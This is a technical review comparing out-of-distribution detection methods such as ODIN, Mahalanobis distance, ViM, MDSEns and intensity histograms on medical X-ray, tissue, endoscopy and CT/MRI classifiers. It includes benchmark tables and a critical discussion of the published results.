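With two classes, the image with the larger gap between its logits gets the higher top probability at any temperature T, so changing T cannot change the order of the images or the AUROC. The small difference in the second X-ray test must come from something else, such as rounding or separate runs. Entropy also gives the same order as the top probability, so a two-class experiment cannot show which of these scores is better.

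Temperature still matters for setting a threshold. After the pixel shift, the X-ray network gave nearly every image a probability close to 1, which left little room for a threshold. A temperature of 5 spread the probabilities out again without affecting the AUROC, while the value of 1,000 used for CIFAR-10 made the network underconfident.

Berger and colleagues called ODIN consistently beneficial, but later tests have not supported this. In an OCT experiment by Araújo and colleagues, ODIN was worse than the plain softmax score at detecting fundus photographs. The drop came from temperature scaling, and adding the pixel shift hardly changed the result. Two later studies, which share an author with Berger and colleagues' 2021 paper, tested ODIN on X-rays, skin images and ultrasound and found much smaller gains than that paper did.

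### Why the choice of layer matters for Mahalanobis distance

Berger and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer, a common choice. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) tested whether another layer would be better by computing the score after every operation in the network, using the training images' class averages and covariances at that point.

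The first tests used artificial faults. A grey square pasted onto CheXpert images was easiest to detect in the earlier layers, and the last hidden layer did poorly. A white ring was easiest to detect at a different depth. This makes sense if early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, while later layers mostly keep information that helps distinguish the classes. A square irrelevant to the diagnosis may then leave a strong trace in the early layers and almost none in the last.

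The next two tests used real X-rays. In the first, a network learned to recognise pleural effusion from X-rays without any medical devices, and the outliers were X-rays with pacemakers, which Anthony and Kamnitsas found by labelling half of CheXpert's frontal X-rays by hand. In the second, another network learned the same task from men's X-rays, and the outliers were women's. These are AUROC values in percent for ResNet18, one of the two architectures they tried.

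| Score | Pacemakers | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 58.4 | 57.0 |
| ODIN, tuned on outliers | 66.1 | 60.4 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| Mahalanobis, sum of all layers | 64.5 | 64.3 |
| Mahalanobis, sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4 | 70.3 |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | 75.1 | 72.2 |

Mahalanobis distance did slightly worse than the softmax score at the last hidden layer. It did about 17 points better at the best layer than at the last. An AUROC reported for "Mahalanobis" therefore depends as much on the choice of layer as on the formula. Berger and colleagues might have got better results on fractures from an earlier layer, but neither group tested this.

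Removing the last hidden layer from the sum raised the AUROC by 6 or 7 points, a large effect for one layer among dozens. The sum used raw distances, which can be much larger in some layers than in others, so the last layer may have had too much influence.

The best layer also differed between the two tests, coming after operation 51 for pacemakers and after operation 44 for women. These layers are fairly close together, so the artificial squares and rings are stronger evidence that no single layer suits every outlier. Lee and colleagues had dealt with this problem by learning a weight for each layer from example outliers. But the weights that suited squares worsened detection of rings, and vice versa, so this solution works only if the hospital knows which fault to expect.

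Anthony and Kamnitsas propose several detectors at different depths. They divide the network into four parts, and for each part they add up the distances d(l) from its layers l:

s = Σ (d(l) − m(l)) / σ(l)

Here m(l) and σ(l) are the average and standard deviation of the distances for training images, used to keep any one layer from dominating. An image counts as out-of-distribution if any of the four scores passes its own threshold.

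The researchers tested this using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of outliers flagged and the share of familiar images accepted. Across both sets of outliers, the four detectors together reached 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for one detector with optimised layer weights. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same kinds of outlier, so they present the result as an upper bound. Combining detectors also increases false alarms. If each of the four independently flagged 5% of good images, together they would flag about 18.5%.

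### Artefacts that make a network more confident

Anthony and Kamnitsas next compared 12 confidence-based and four feature-based scores in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024). They trained networks on skin images without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then used images with rulers or annotations as outliers. These are covariate shifts because the artefacts carry no diagnostic information.

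For each score, they measured the usual AUROC for separating outliers from familiar images and a second AUROC for separating wrong diagnoses from correct ones. The second shows whether a flag helps to catch errors. The table gives selected results for ResNet18, in percent.

| Score | Rulers: outliers | Rulers: errors | Annotations: outliers | Annotations: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 49.3 | 64.0 | 55.8 | 66.3 |
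| Energy | 48.5 | 63.6 | 57.6 | 69.8 |
| Ensemble | 49.9 | 64.2 | 56.0 | 66.4 |
| ODIN, tuned on outliers | 64.6 | 58.6 | 58.7 | 67.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.9 | 62.1 | 77.1 | 52.7 |
| Gram matrices | 53.6 | 54.8 | 63.6 | 51.4 |

Mahalanobis distance was much better than confidence-based scores at finding rulers and annotations, but worse at finding wrong diagnoses. On ultrasound, it was hardly better than guessing at the second task. ODIN beat the softmax score at detecting rulers by 15 points here, but by only 0.1 points with the other architecture, VGG16.

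To find out why, Anthony and Kamnitsas covered each ruler or annotation in all 478 images with artefacts, using pixels from elsewhere in the same image, then compared the network's output with and without the artefact. Some artefacts led to predictions as confident as those for familiar images, and some changed the diagnosis.

The formula for the logits shows how this can happen. Suppose an artefact changes the penultimate-layer features from h to h + a. The gap between the logits of classes 1 and 2 then changes by

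(w(1) − w(2)) · a

If class 1 was already ahead and this product is positive, the network becomes more confident. This can happen when a ruler's markings resemble an intensity pattern that happened to accompany one diagnosis in the training data. If the product is near zero, confidence stays the same and the softmax score misses the artefact. Mahalanobis distance can still detect it because it responds to a change in any direction, so it may also flag changes that leave the diagnosis correct.

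Feature-based scores did better in this study partly because of the choice of layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas computed Mahalanobis distance early in the network because earlier work had shown that rulers and similar artefacts stand out there. A hospital that does not know what its outliers will look like cannot choose the layer this way. Gram matrices, another feature-based method, were hardly better than guessing on rulers with ResNet18.

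The authors recommend first removing images with a large Mahalanobis distance and then those with a low softmax probability. In their test with VGG16, the softmax filter alone improved accuracy but left the proportion of outliers almost unchanged, and a larger share of the accepted outliers were diagnosed correctly only because of the artefact. The Mahalanobis filter alone removed more outliers but sometimes lowered accuracy. Using both filters gave the best result but also rejected more images than either one alone. A stricter softmax threshold would probably have raised accuracy too, so some of the benefit may come from rejecting more images.

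Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025) returned to the same types of artefact with newer methods in *DIsoN*. Their own method trains a small classifier to separate each new image from the training images and counts how many rounds of training this takes. An image that takes few rounds is probably out-of-distribution. The training images stay with the developer, who exchanges only network weights with the hospital.

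| Score | Pacemakers | Rulers | Annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 63.4 | 61.5 | 54.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.5 | 72.7 | 60.8 |
| DIsoN | 83.9 | 88.0 | 66.6 |

DIsoN has the highest AUROC values in the comparison, but it takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes per image. Among the older scores, Mahalanobis distance was again worse than the softmax score on pacemakers, and its lead on annotations was 6.5 points, compared with 21 in the 2024 study. Both studies used a ResNet18, so implementation details can change the result considerably even when the formula and the type of outlier are the same.

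### Medical images or harder tests

Berger and colleagues concluded that success on a photograph task does not directly translate to a medical one. This is true of the tasks they compared, and Gutbrod and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion with 24 methods. But the CIFAR-10 and CheXpert experiments differed in more than the type of image. The CheXpert experiment had two classes instead of ten, a different network architecture and less accurate classifiers. Its outliers were X-rays of the same part of the body, while the CIFAR-10 outliers were house numbers, which look nothing like animals or vehicles. A fairer photograph test would train a network to tell cats from dogs and then show it foxes.

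Harder outliers probably explain a large part of the drop. Cao and colleagues used the same X-ray classifier for all three kinds of outlier, and the unseen conditions were the only kind on which every method failed. In Wagner and colleagues' tests of one tissue classifier, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 63.2% on tissue from other scanners, stains or cancer types, and 90.4% on images from quite different medical applications. The softmax score rose from 55.2% to 81.1%. Changing only the outliers thus moved the AUROC of both methods by more than 25 points. For comparison, Mahalanobis distance fell by 40 points between Berger and colleagues' photographs and their first X-ray test.

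Nor does Mahalanobis distance need medical images to fail, as its poor results with the network trained on Pascal VOC showed.

With only two classes, temperature scaling is mathematically irrelevant. The other effects of having few classes are hard to judge. Cao and colleagues' frontal X-ray classifier predicted ten conditions, yet its outputs were not useful for detecting new ones, so having more classes is not enough.

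Small datasets cannot explain the X-ray results either, because the NIH collection has 112,120 images. They could have affected the ruler and annotation results, where the networks trained on only about 1,260 skin images and 500 ultrasound images.

Classifier accuracy may also explain the results. Across Berger and colleagues' three tests, the softmax score detected outliers less well as the classifier became less accurate. If a network often assigns low confidence to ordinary images, its confidence has less room to fall on outliers. But the outliers also changed between tests, and three tests are too few to separate the two effects.

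Isolating the effect of medical images would require photograph and X-ray networks with the same number of classes, similar amounts of data and similar accuracy. The outliers would also have to be equally close to the training images. This is the hardest condition to meet, because nobody has a common scale for comparing a fox among dogs with a fracture among enlarged hearts. None of these studies attempted such a match. Hospitals still have good reason not to trust a ranking of methods based on photographs of house numbers, but the studies don't show whether a photograph benchmark with two similar classes and close outliers would have predicted the X-ray results.

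## OpenMIBOOD: 24 natural-image methods on tissue, endoscopy and brain scans

The early comparisons tested fairly few methods, and results on X-rays often disagreed with results on photographs. For *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod and colleagues ran 24 post-hoc methods on three medical classifiers and also on ImageNet, so the whole rankings can be compared.

### Three classifiers and three grades of shift

The first classifier labels 50 × 50 pixel crops from stained tumour slides as showing a dividing cell, a lookalike or neither. The second labels video frames from gallbladder operations with one of six instruments or "no instrument". The third sorts three-dimensional MRI brain scans into those of cognitively normal people and those of people with Alzheimer's disease. On test images similar to their training images, their F1 scores were 81.88%, 80.08% and 73.65%, so all three make a fair number of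 mistakes even on these.

The benchmark draws on 14 datasets and sorts the unfamiliar images into three grades.

| Classifier | Covariate shift | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Two other scanners | Other tumour types, some from dogs | Cervical cells, needle samples of breast tissue |
| Endoscopy | Medium smoke, heavy smoke | Other instruments, bowel surgery, robotic surgery on pigs | Bowel polyps, cataract surgery |
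| Brain MRI | Another scanner, another MRI setting | Strokes, large tumours, CT scans | MRI scans of the heart and abdomen |

OpenMIBOOD counts a CT scan of a familiar brain as near-OOD, although the diagnosis has not changed. Gutbrod and colleagues make this exception when an image looks so different that the classifier can't be expected to handle it. The exception partly answers Hong and colleagues' objection to the two-way division.

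The in-distribution test sets are small, with 251 crops from five slides, 427 video frames and 181 brain scans. The video frames all come from one operation, so if that operation looked unusual, it would affect every endoscopy result.

### Residual, ViM and MDSEns

Three of the four best methods in the benchmark have not appeared earlier in this report. The fourth is plain Mahalanobis distance, computed at the last hidden layer.

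Residual looks at the directions in which training images hardly vary. It computes one covariance matrix for the features of all training images, ignoring their classes. The eigenvectors of this matrix are directions in feature space, and each eigenvalue gives the variance along its direction. Residual keeps the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, as the columns of a matrix R, and measures how long the feature vector is in those directions alone:

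s = ‖Rᵀ(h − m)‖, where m is a fixed centre point

Residual relies on the assumption that familiar images vary mainly along a limited number of directions, so a large component in any other direction suggests a foreign image. In the earlier three-class example, the training images vary less along the second feature than along the first, so Residual scores an image by the size of its second feature alone, measured from the centre at (0, 0). The ordinary image at (2.5, 0.5) scores 0.5 and the outlier at (8, 5) scores 5, well above the threshold of about 3 that accepts 95% of training images. But an image at (8, 0) scores 0, although its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is 36. Residual cannot detect an outlier that is extreme only in a direction where training images vary a lot.

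ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds the class outputs. It multiplies the residual by a constant α, which puts it on the same scale as the logits, and treats the result as the logit of an extra class for foreign images. Comparing this virtual logit with the real ones gives:

s = α‖Rᵀ(h − m)‖ − log Σ exp z(c)

The second term is the energy score at a temperature of 1, so ViM is a scaled residual plus the energy. Adding the energy helps when both terms are higher for foreign images. The outlier at (8, 5) has a higher residual than the ordinary image but a lower energy, so the two terms have opposite effects on its score.

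MDSEns is the full detector of Lee and colleagues, which combines Mahalanobis distances d(l) from many layers l:

s = Σ a(l) · d(l)

A logistic regression chooses the weights a(l) by learning to separate familiar images from example outliers.

The example outliers came from held-out parts of the near-OOD datasets. For example, one of the four videos of robotic operations went into the validation set and the other three into the test set. Many of the other methods used the same validation images to choose one or two settings, such as the number of neighbours. The softmax score and plain Mahalanobis distance have no such settings. MDSEns could benefit most from these images because it could learn which layers respond to the datasets in the test. The tuning did not use the covariate-shifted or far-OOD sets.

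### The medical results and the ImageNet results

The table gives AUROC in percent for near-OOD images. It includes SCALE, which rescales the features before computing the energy, because SCALE ranked first on ImageNet.

| Method | Tissue | Endoscopy | Brain MRI | Medical average | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 91.84 | 97.11 | 99.46 | 96.14 | 54.48 |
| ViM | 62.67 | 81.14 | 98.40 | 80.74 | 72.08 |
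| Residual | 65.78 | 76.99 | 96.70 | 79.82 | 48.37 |
| Mahalanobis | 63.21 | 76.48 | 96.15 | 78.61 | 55.44 |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.63 | 55.44 | 97.66 | 71.58 | 71.10 |
| SCALE | 55.71 | 38.97 | 84.32 | 59.67 | 81.36 |
| Maximum softmax | 55.90 | 50.16 | 53.50 | 53.19 | 76.02 |
| Energy | 56.85 | 40.18 | 49.39 | 48.81 | 76.35 |

Results differ greatly between the three tasks, which the averages don't show. On brain scans, several feature-based methods are nearly perfect, while softmax and energy are close to guessing. On tissue, every method except MDSEns scores 66% or lower.

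ViM ranks second here but may still not be good enough for a clinic. To catch 95% of the near-OOD images, it would have to flag 48.79% of ordinary images on average, and 83.95% in the tissue test. The softmax score would have to flag 91.71% on average.

The top four methods on medical images were MDSEns, ViM, Residual and Mahalanobis distance, which ranked 23rd, 19th, 24th and 22nd of 24 on ImageNet. Across all 24 methods, the rank correlation between the medical and ImageNet near-OOD averages is about −0.47. Without those four and nearest neighbours, it is about zero, so the ImageNet ranking is almost no help in predicting how the other 19 methods rank on medical images.

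Gutbrod and colleagues call ViM the closest to an all-round method because it did tolerably well on both photographs and medical images. They also conclude that confidence-based scores suit photographs and feature-based scores suit medical images. That division is too simple even for ImageNet, where two methods that use features, ViM (92.68%) and nearest neighbours (90.18%), beat the confidence-based energy (89.61%) and softmax (85.23%) scores on the far-OOD sets.

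### Robotic instruments that look like a familiar grasper

A detector scores below 50% when it tends to rate outliers as more normal than ordinary images. In the endoscopy test, the classifier's average confidence when it answered "Grasper" was 79.07% on ordinary frames and 94.04% on frames from robotic surgery on pigs, which showed instruments absent from its training data. A detector that treats high confidence as a sign of a normal image therefore ranks the pig frames as more normal than the ordinary ones.

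Gutbrod and colleagues plotted the features and found most of the robotic frames near the grasper class. They suggest that the classifier tends to use this label for any instrument that doesn't clearly belong to another class. Its confidence on ordinary frames was also modest, perhaps because it was trained on only four operations and tested on a fifth. This made it easier for the outliers to score higher.

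Gutbrod and colleagues report an AUROC of 34.61% for the softmax score on this set and 14.38% for energy. Given a random robotic frame and a random ordinary one, energy scores the robotic frame as more foreign only about one time in seven. Reversing the sign of the energy score would raise its AUROC here to 85.62%, but would lower it from 60.77% to 39.23% on unfamiliar instruments in gallbladder surgery.

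Feature-based scores performed very differently on the robotic frames. Residual reached 95.46% and Mahalanobis distance 94.81%, but nearest neighbours reached only 40.92%. Residual and Mahalanobis distance give extra weight to feature directions in which the training images hardly vary. Nearest neighbours uses an ordinary distance, which depends mostly on the directions with large variance, and in those directions the robotic frames probably resemble graspers.

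Some of the other below-chance results are less informative about the detectors. The classifier was also more confident in "no instrument" on pictures of bowel polyps than on ordinary frames. Only ten of the 1,000 polyp pictures contain an instrument, so "no instrument" is correct for the other 990. The benchmark still counts accepting them as an error because they come from another field of medicine. A hospital might also want them rejected, but the classifier's confident answer is correct here, unlike when it calls a robotic tool a grasper.

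### Surgical smoke

Surgeons seal tissue with heat, which produces smoke that can block the camera's view. Gutbrod and colleagues graded smoke as medium if the instrument remained clearly distinguishable and as heavy if it did not. These are the AUROC values, in percent, for separating smoky frames from clear ones.

| Method | Medium smoke | Heavy smoke |
|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 45.67 | 84.43 |
| ViM | 63.64 | 81.14 |
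| Residual | 39.11 | 75.13 |
| Mahalanobis | 38.25 | 73.84 |
| Nearest neighbours | 24.01 | 44.09 |
| Maximum softmax | 23.77 | 40.30 |
| Energy | 23.74 | 40.25 |

Only three of the 24 methods did better than guessing on medium smoke, and ViM was the best of them. The paper's discussion describes Residual as robust and says the poor energy score degraded ViM. This is probably wrong, because the detailed results and the table of averages both put ViM ahead. Over both levels of smoke, ViM averaged 72.39% and Residual 57.12%. ViM's lead may come from its settings, since the tuning gave the two methods different numbers of directions.

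Gutbrod and colleagues attribute the poor results to the smoke's location. It often drifts through parts of the picture without an instrument, but the classifier bases its decisions mainly on the region around the instrument, so the features may contain little trace of the smoke. The researchers suggest that a classifier trained to recognise organs would probably react more strongly.

This explains results near 50% but not results near 24%. The way the team divided the videos may explain the lower results. The clear test frames come from one operation that was not used in training. The smoky test frames come from five operations, four of which also supplied training frames. Many smoky frames may therefore show the same organs under the same light as the training images, and so resemble them more than clear frames from a new patient do. The very low result for nearest neighbours fits this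 explanation. Comparing smoky and clear frames from the unseen operation alone would test it.

Failing to flag frames with medium smoke may not matter much, because a classifier can still name a visible instrument correctly. Missing heavy smoke is more serious, because the instrument is barely visible. The confidence-based scores in the table ranked these heavy-smoke frames as more familiar than clear ones, whereas MDSEns and ViM largely distinguished the two.

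### A new tumour or a new scanner

Gutbrod and colleagues mark the MDSEns result as potentially misleading. Their tissue data show why, because two of the seven near-OOD sets came from the same institute, scanner and staining protocol as the training slides and differed only in tumour type.

| What differs from the training slides | MDSEns AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Scanner only, two sets | 98.56 and 99.82 |
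| Tumour type only, two sets | 71.50 and 73.78 |
| Tumour type plus scanner or stain, five sets | 98.95 to 99.71 |

MDSEns detects a new scanner almost perfectly, even when the tumour is familiar. It loses most of its advantage on the two sets where only the tumour changes. To catch 95% of the crops in either set, it would have to flag about 85% of ordinary crops. This is probably because MDSEns uses early layers, which respond to simple properties such as edges and colours. Gutbrod and colleagues cite earlier work in which plain brightness statistics did about as well as deeper features.

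MDSEns was still the best method on both sets where only the tumour was new. The next best values were 64.48% and 59.91%. But MDSEns learned its weights partly from slides showing those same tumours, so even 71.50% may be optimistic for a tumour that wasn't in those slides.

The detector would work well for a hospital laboratory that needs a warning when slides arrive from an untested scanner, but the high average would mislead a laboratory that relies on the detector to flag an unfamiliar cancer on slides from its own scanner.

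The brain results have the same problem, although Gutbrod and colleagues discuss it less. ViM separated stroke patients from the ordinary scans with an AUROC of 98.19%, but it also reached 97.63% on scans from a different machine that showed only the two familiar conditions. The stroke scans came from another collection, so ViM may have responded to how they were made rather than to the stroke. The benchmark has no brain scans of a new disease from the familiar machines, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

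### Do low contrast and few classes explain the ranking?

Gutbrod and colleagues suggest an explanation for the different rankings but leave the question open. Pixel brightness varies less in their medical images, with an average standard deviation of 0.148 for tissue and 0.149 for endoscopy, against 0.226 for ImageNet. Medical classifiers also tend to have few classes. Together, these properties might produce more compact groups of features, which would make distances more useful.

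OpenMIBOOD's results fit the explanation poorly. Tissue and endoscopy have almost the same pixel variation, but feature-based methods led confidence-based methods by an average of 10 points on tissue and 21 on endoscopy. The number of classes doesn't predict the lead either. The lead was largest for the brain classifier, which has two classes, and smallest for the tissue classifier, which has three.

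*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) allows a better test, with later experiments on 22 existing methods using photographs, medical images and pictures from industrial inspection. Two of the photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, contain similar small pictures but have 10 and 100 classes. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, average near-OOD AUROC fell from 84.2% to 58.8% for Mahalanobis distance and from 80.7% to 46.3% for Residual, but only from 88.0% to 80.3% for the softmax score. This supports the idea that many classes hurt these two feature-based methods in particular. However, the two classifiers probably also differ in accuracy, and the softmax score was ahead of both methods even with 10 classes.

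The pattern seen on medical images can also occur on industrial ones. For a classifier of wheat grains, energy had an average AUROC of 26.11% and Mahalanobis distance 98.64%. For another task in the same collection, which covers food products more broadly, energy had 94.09% and Mahalanobis distance 88.96%, so the ranking can reverse between two tasks that use the same kind of image.

The strongest evidence against the explanation comes from ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with different weights from the one in the *OpenMIBOOD* comparison. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, on the same two near-OOD sets.

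| Method | ImageNet results of Gutbrod and colleagues | ImageNet results of Krumpl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 81.4 | 68.0 |
| Energy | 76.4 | 54.4 |
| Maximum softmax | 76.0 | 72.5 |
| ViM | 72.1 | 65.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4 | 76.5 |
| Residual | 48.4 | 62.5 |

Energy lost 22 points and Mahalanobis distance gained 21, although the photographs and the 1,000 classes stayed the same. The two teams also tuned and fitted the methods slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain changes this large. The way a network is trained can evidently reverse which of the two methods performs better.

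The same three researchers studied this effect separately in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which tests 21 post-hoc methods on 56 ResNet-50 models, each trained on ImageNet with a different strategy. Krumpl and colleagues cite that study as part of the evidence that feature-based methods are more stable across training strategies.

A method's performance also depends on the design of the network. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Rakotoarivony, 2025) compared methods on a convolutional network and a transformer, both classifying ImageNet photographs. One version of ASH, which removes weak features before computing the energy, had an average AUROC of 92.94% on the convolutional network and 61.38% on the transformer. The average for Mahalanobis distance rose from 83.57% on the convolutional network to 92.31% on the transformer.

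Gutbrod and colleagues used one trained network for each medical task and one for ImageNet, so their comparison doesn't separate the effects of image type and training. Unlike the ImageNet network, the medical classifiers started from weights learned on photographs or everyday videos and then trained on small medical sets. The number of classes probably also affects the rankings. Nobody has tested the effect of pixel variation on its own, which would require training otherwise identical networks on normal and low-contrast copies of the same pictures.

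### The 2026 rerun and PRISM

Krumpl and colleagues also repeated the *OpenMIBOOD* tests, using the classifiers that Gutbrod's team released. MDSEns again came first among the existing methods, with an average AUROC of 98.41%, and Residual followed at 85.40%. Mahalanobis distance averaged 83.51%, ViM 81.02%, nearest neighbours 75.52%, the softmax score 57.82% and energy 55.10%.

These averages include far-OOD images and a new "extreme" group with everyday photographs and handwritten digits, so they are not directly comparable with the 2025 averages. The leading feature-based methods still generally outperformed the confidence-based ones, but ViM fell behind Residual and Mahalanobis distance. The rerun used the same networks, so it is stronger evidence that the earlier measurements were right than that the ranking would hold for newly trained medical classifiers. It also left out the covariate-shifted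 sets, so it did not repeat the test on smoke.

The rerun strengthens the objection to MDSEns. Krumpl and colleagues fitted its layer weights on one outlier dataset at a time, then tested the method on the others. The weights were highest for early layers on some tissue sets, middle layers on endoscopy and deep layers on ImageNet. They differed even between two near-OOD sets for the same ImageNet classifier. This agrees with what Anthony and Kamnitsas found using artificial squares and rings.

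Their own method, PRISM, uses many layers without needing example outliers. It averages each layer's output over the positions in the image, scales the resulting vector to length one and joins the vectors from all chosen layers into one long vector. It then finds the 512 directions in which the training images vary most and computes two quantities. The first, D, is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class within those directions. The second, r, is the part of the vector that lies outside them. The score is their product:

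s = D · ‖r‖²

PRISM averaged 94.86% on the medical tests, 3.6 points below MDSEns and more than nine above Residual. Its second factor alone scored 95.72%, slightly better than the product of the two, while the first alone scored 91.42%. On ImageNet, the first factor did much better, at 89.94% against 76.39% for the second. The medical outliers in this benchmark seem to differ from the training images mainly in directions where those images vary little, which would also help explain why Residual does well on them.

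PRISM may share the weakness of MDSEns, because it also uses early layers that can respond to a scanner or stain. Krumpl and colleagues report the tissue results as averages over each category of outliers, so the results for the two sets in which only the tumour type changed can't be seen separately. It is therefore unclear whether PRISM would recognise an unfamiliar tumour on a familiar scanner any better than MDSEns does.

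## CT and MRI volumes, and detectors that use only simple image statistics

MDSEns, the strongest detector in the tests by Gutbrod and colleagues, reacted far more to a new scanner or stain than to a new tumour. Detecting a change such as a new scanner or stain may not require a neural network. In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) compared six learned detectors with one that only counts how much of a scan has each level of brightness.

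### Two segmentation tasks and thirteen shifts

The networks in this study segment scans instead of classifying them. Each network predicts whether each voxel, a three-dimensional pixel, belongs to the abnormality a doctor is looking for. One network marks lung nodules on chest CT scans. The other marks vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour of the hearing and balance nerve, on brain MRI scans. Vasiliuk and colleagues used 883 CT scans, a fifth of them for testing, and 239 MRI scans, a third for testing.

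They measured segmentation quality with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes. A perfect match scores 1. On familiar test scans, the average score was 0.50 for nodules and 0.92 for schwannoma.

The real outliers differ in scanner, disease or part of the body. In one MRI test, the team tried to isolate the effect of disease by choosing scans of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, that matched the training scans in type and scanner model. The healthy brain scans are less well matched because they come from another manufacturer's machines and lack the contrast agent used in the training scans. A detector could therefore flag them for these differences rather than for the absence of a tumour.

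The team made the other outliers by damaging familiar test scans. They blurred part of a scan, changed its contrast, added noise or warped the tissue. Three faults are specific to MRI: stripes caused by stray values in the raw signal, low resolution along one axis, and patient movement.

### From a scan to a histogram to a score

To make scans comparable, the Intensity Histogram Features detector first resamples each one to voxels of 1 × 1 × 1.5 mm. It then limits CT brightness to between −1350 and 300 Hounsfield units, a standard scale on which air is −1000 and water is 0. MRI has no such scale, so the detector limits each MRI scan to the range between its own 1st and 99th percentiles. It then rescales brightness to run from 0 to 1, divides that range into bins, and records the share of voxels in each bin as the histogram e(x).

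An optional second step, principal component analysis, shortens the list while keeping 99.99% of the variation among training histograms. It mainly prevents numerical problems when the detector uses Mahalanobis distance.

The last step measures the distance to the most similar training scan t:

s = min over t of ‖e(x) − e(t)‖

Suppose there are only three bins, and two training scans have the histograms (0.50, 0.20, 0.30) and (0.46, 0.22, 0.32). A new scan with (0.49, 0.21, 0.30) is 0.014 from the closer training scan. A scan of another body part with (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) is 0.245 from the closer one, so a threshold between these two distances flags only the scan of the other body part.

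A second version replaces the distance to the nearest neighbour with the Mahalanobis distance to the average training histogram. It did about as well on MRI but clearly worse on CT.

### The histogram beside the learned detectors

The closest learned competitor, SVD, also measures the distance to the nearest training scan, but it summarises the segmentation network's features instead of the brightness. MOOD-1 is a separate network trained to find artificial defects, built from winning entries to the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge (MOOD). The table gives FPR95 in percent, where lower is better and guessing gives 95%.

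| Outliers | Histogram | SVD | MOOD-1 | Generalized ODIN | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT: head | 0 | 0 | 12 | 55 | 56 |
| CT: abdomen | 51 | 13 | 56 | 56 | 78 |
| CT: COVID-19 | 54 | 75 | 51 | 54 | 87 |
| CT: other scanners | 88 | 89 | 73 | 92 | 83 |
| CT: warped tissue | 15 | 37 | 16 | 59 | 84 |
| CT: local damage | 49 | 37 | 11 | 89 | 81 |
| MRI: glioblastoma | 0 | 0 | 10 | 21 | 86 |
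| MRI: healthy | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 85 |
| MRI: other scanners | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 89 |
| MRI: stripes | 0 | 36 | 88 | 88 | 73 |
| MRI: low resolution | 9 | 20 | 57 | 88 | 81 |
| MRI: movement | 0 | 58 | 73 | 93 | 91 |
| MRI: local damage | 47 | 33 | 30 | 56 | 75 |
| CT average | 43 | 42 | 36 | 67 | 78 |
| MRI average | 8 | 21 | 41 | 50 | 83 |

Averaged over CT and MRI, the histogram accepted about 25% of outliers and SVD about 31%. The histogram's lead comes entirely from MRI, since on CT SVD matched it and MOOD-1 did better.

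The CT ranking is uncertain because some of the published values contradict each other. For MOOD-1 on local damage to CT scans, the paper reports an AUROC of 80%, but also that the detector accepts only 11% of outliers when it accepts 95% of familiar scans. Those rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.89, or about 85%. By average AUROC on CT, the histogram leads with 88%, followed by SVD with 83%, while MOOD-1 has 70%.

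The difference between CT and MRI makes sense because CT scanners share a calibrated brightness scale, so a new machine probably changes the histogram only a little. MRI brightness depends heavily on the machine and its settings. The MRI training scans also seem to come from one scanner model, which would make scans from any other model stand out.

Even the glioblastoma result may have little to do with glioblastoma, because those scans match the training scans in type and scanner model but come from another collection. Vasiliuk and colleagues acknowledge that their outliers may differ from the training data in unintended ways.

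Entropy failed badly on healthy and glioblastoma scans, with AUROCs of 15% and 14% respectively. This happened because the team averaged entropy over the region that the network marked, and gave a scan the lowest possible OOD score if the network marked nothing. Most of these scans contain no schwannoma for the network to mark, so they got lower OOD scores than the training scans did.

### Flags on scans the network could handle

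In three tests, the histogram was a poor guide to how well the network segmented the scans. It flagged every MRI scan from the other scanners, although the network segmented them almost as well as familiar scans (Dice score 0.89 against 0.92). It also flagged every scan with simulated movement, where the Dice score was 0.91. On CT scans from other scanners, the Dice score fell from 0.50 to 0.18, but the histogram failed to flag 88% of the scans.

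The network should mark nothing on a scan of a healthy brain, and the published average and spread of the Dice score imply that it did so for about 85% of these scans. Rejecting healthy scans lowers the FPR95 but discards mostly correct answers. Vasiliuk and colleagues raise this objection themselves and suggest that benchmarks should perhaps count such rejections as errors.

### Two scans with the same histogram

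A histogram records how many voxels have each brightness but not where they are, so two chest CT scans of 20 million voxels each can have identical histograms even if only one shows a lesion of a kind absent from the training data. For example, a lesion in the lung that is 1 cm across and as bright as muscle fills about 350 voxels at the detector's resolution, all of which would otherwise show lung. If that patient's lungs are also 350 voxels larger than the other patient's, and the chest wall 350 voxels smaller, every bin has the same count in both scans. If the scan without the lesion is in the training set, the scan with the lesion gets a distance of zero, which marks it as maximally familiar.

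The detector can miss the lesion even if the counts don't match exactly, because those 350 voxels are less than 0.002% of the scan and ordinary differences in body size change the histogram far more. A learned detector could in principle pick up muscle-like brightness in the middle of a lung.

The first step also discards information. It makes all CT values above 300 Hounsfield units identical, so moderately dense bone and metal look the same in the histogram. Doubling the brightness of a whole MRI scan doesn't change its histogram, because the rescaling removes the difference.

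### The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge

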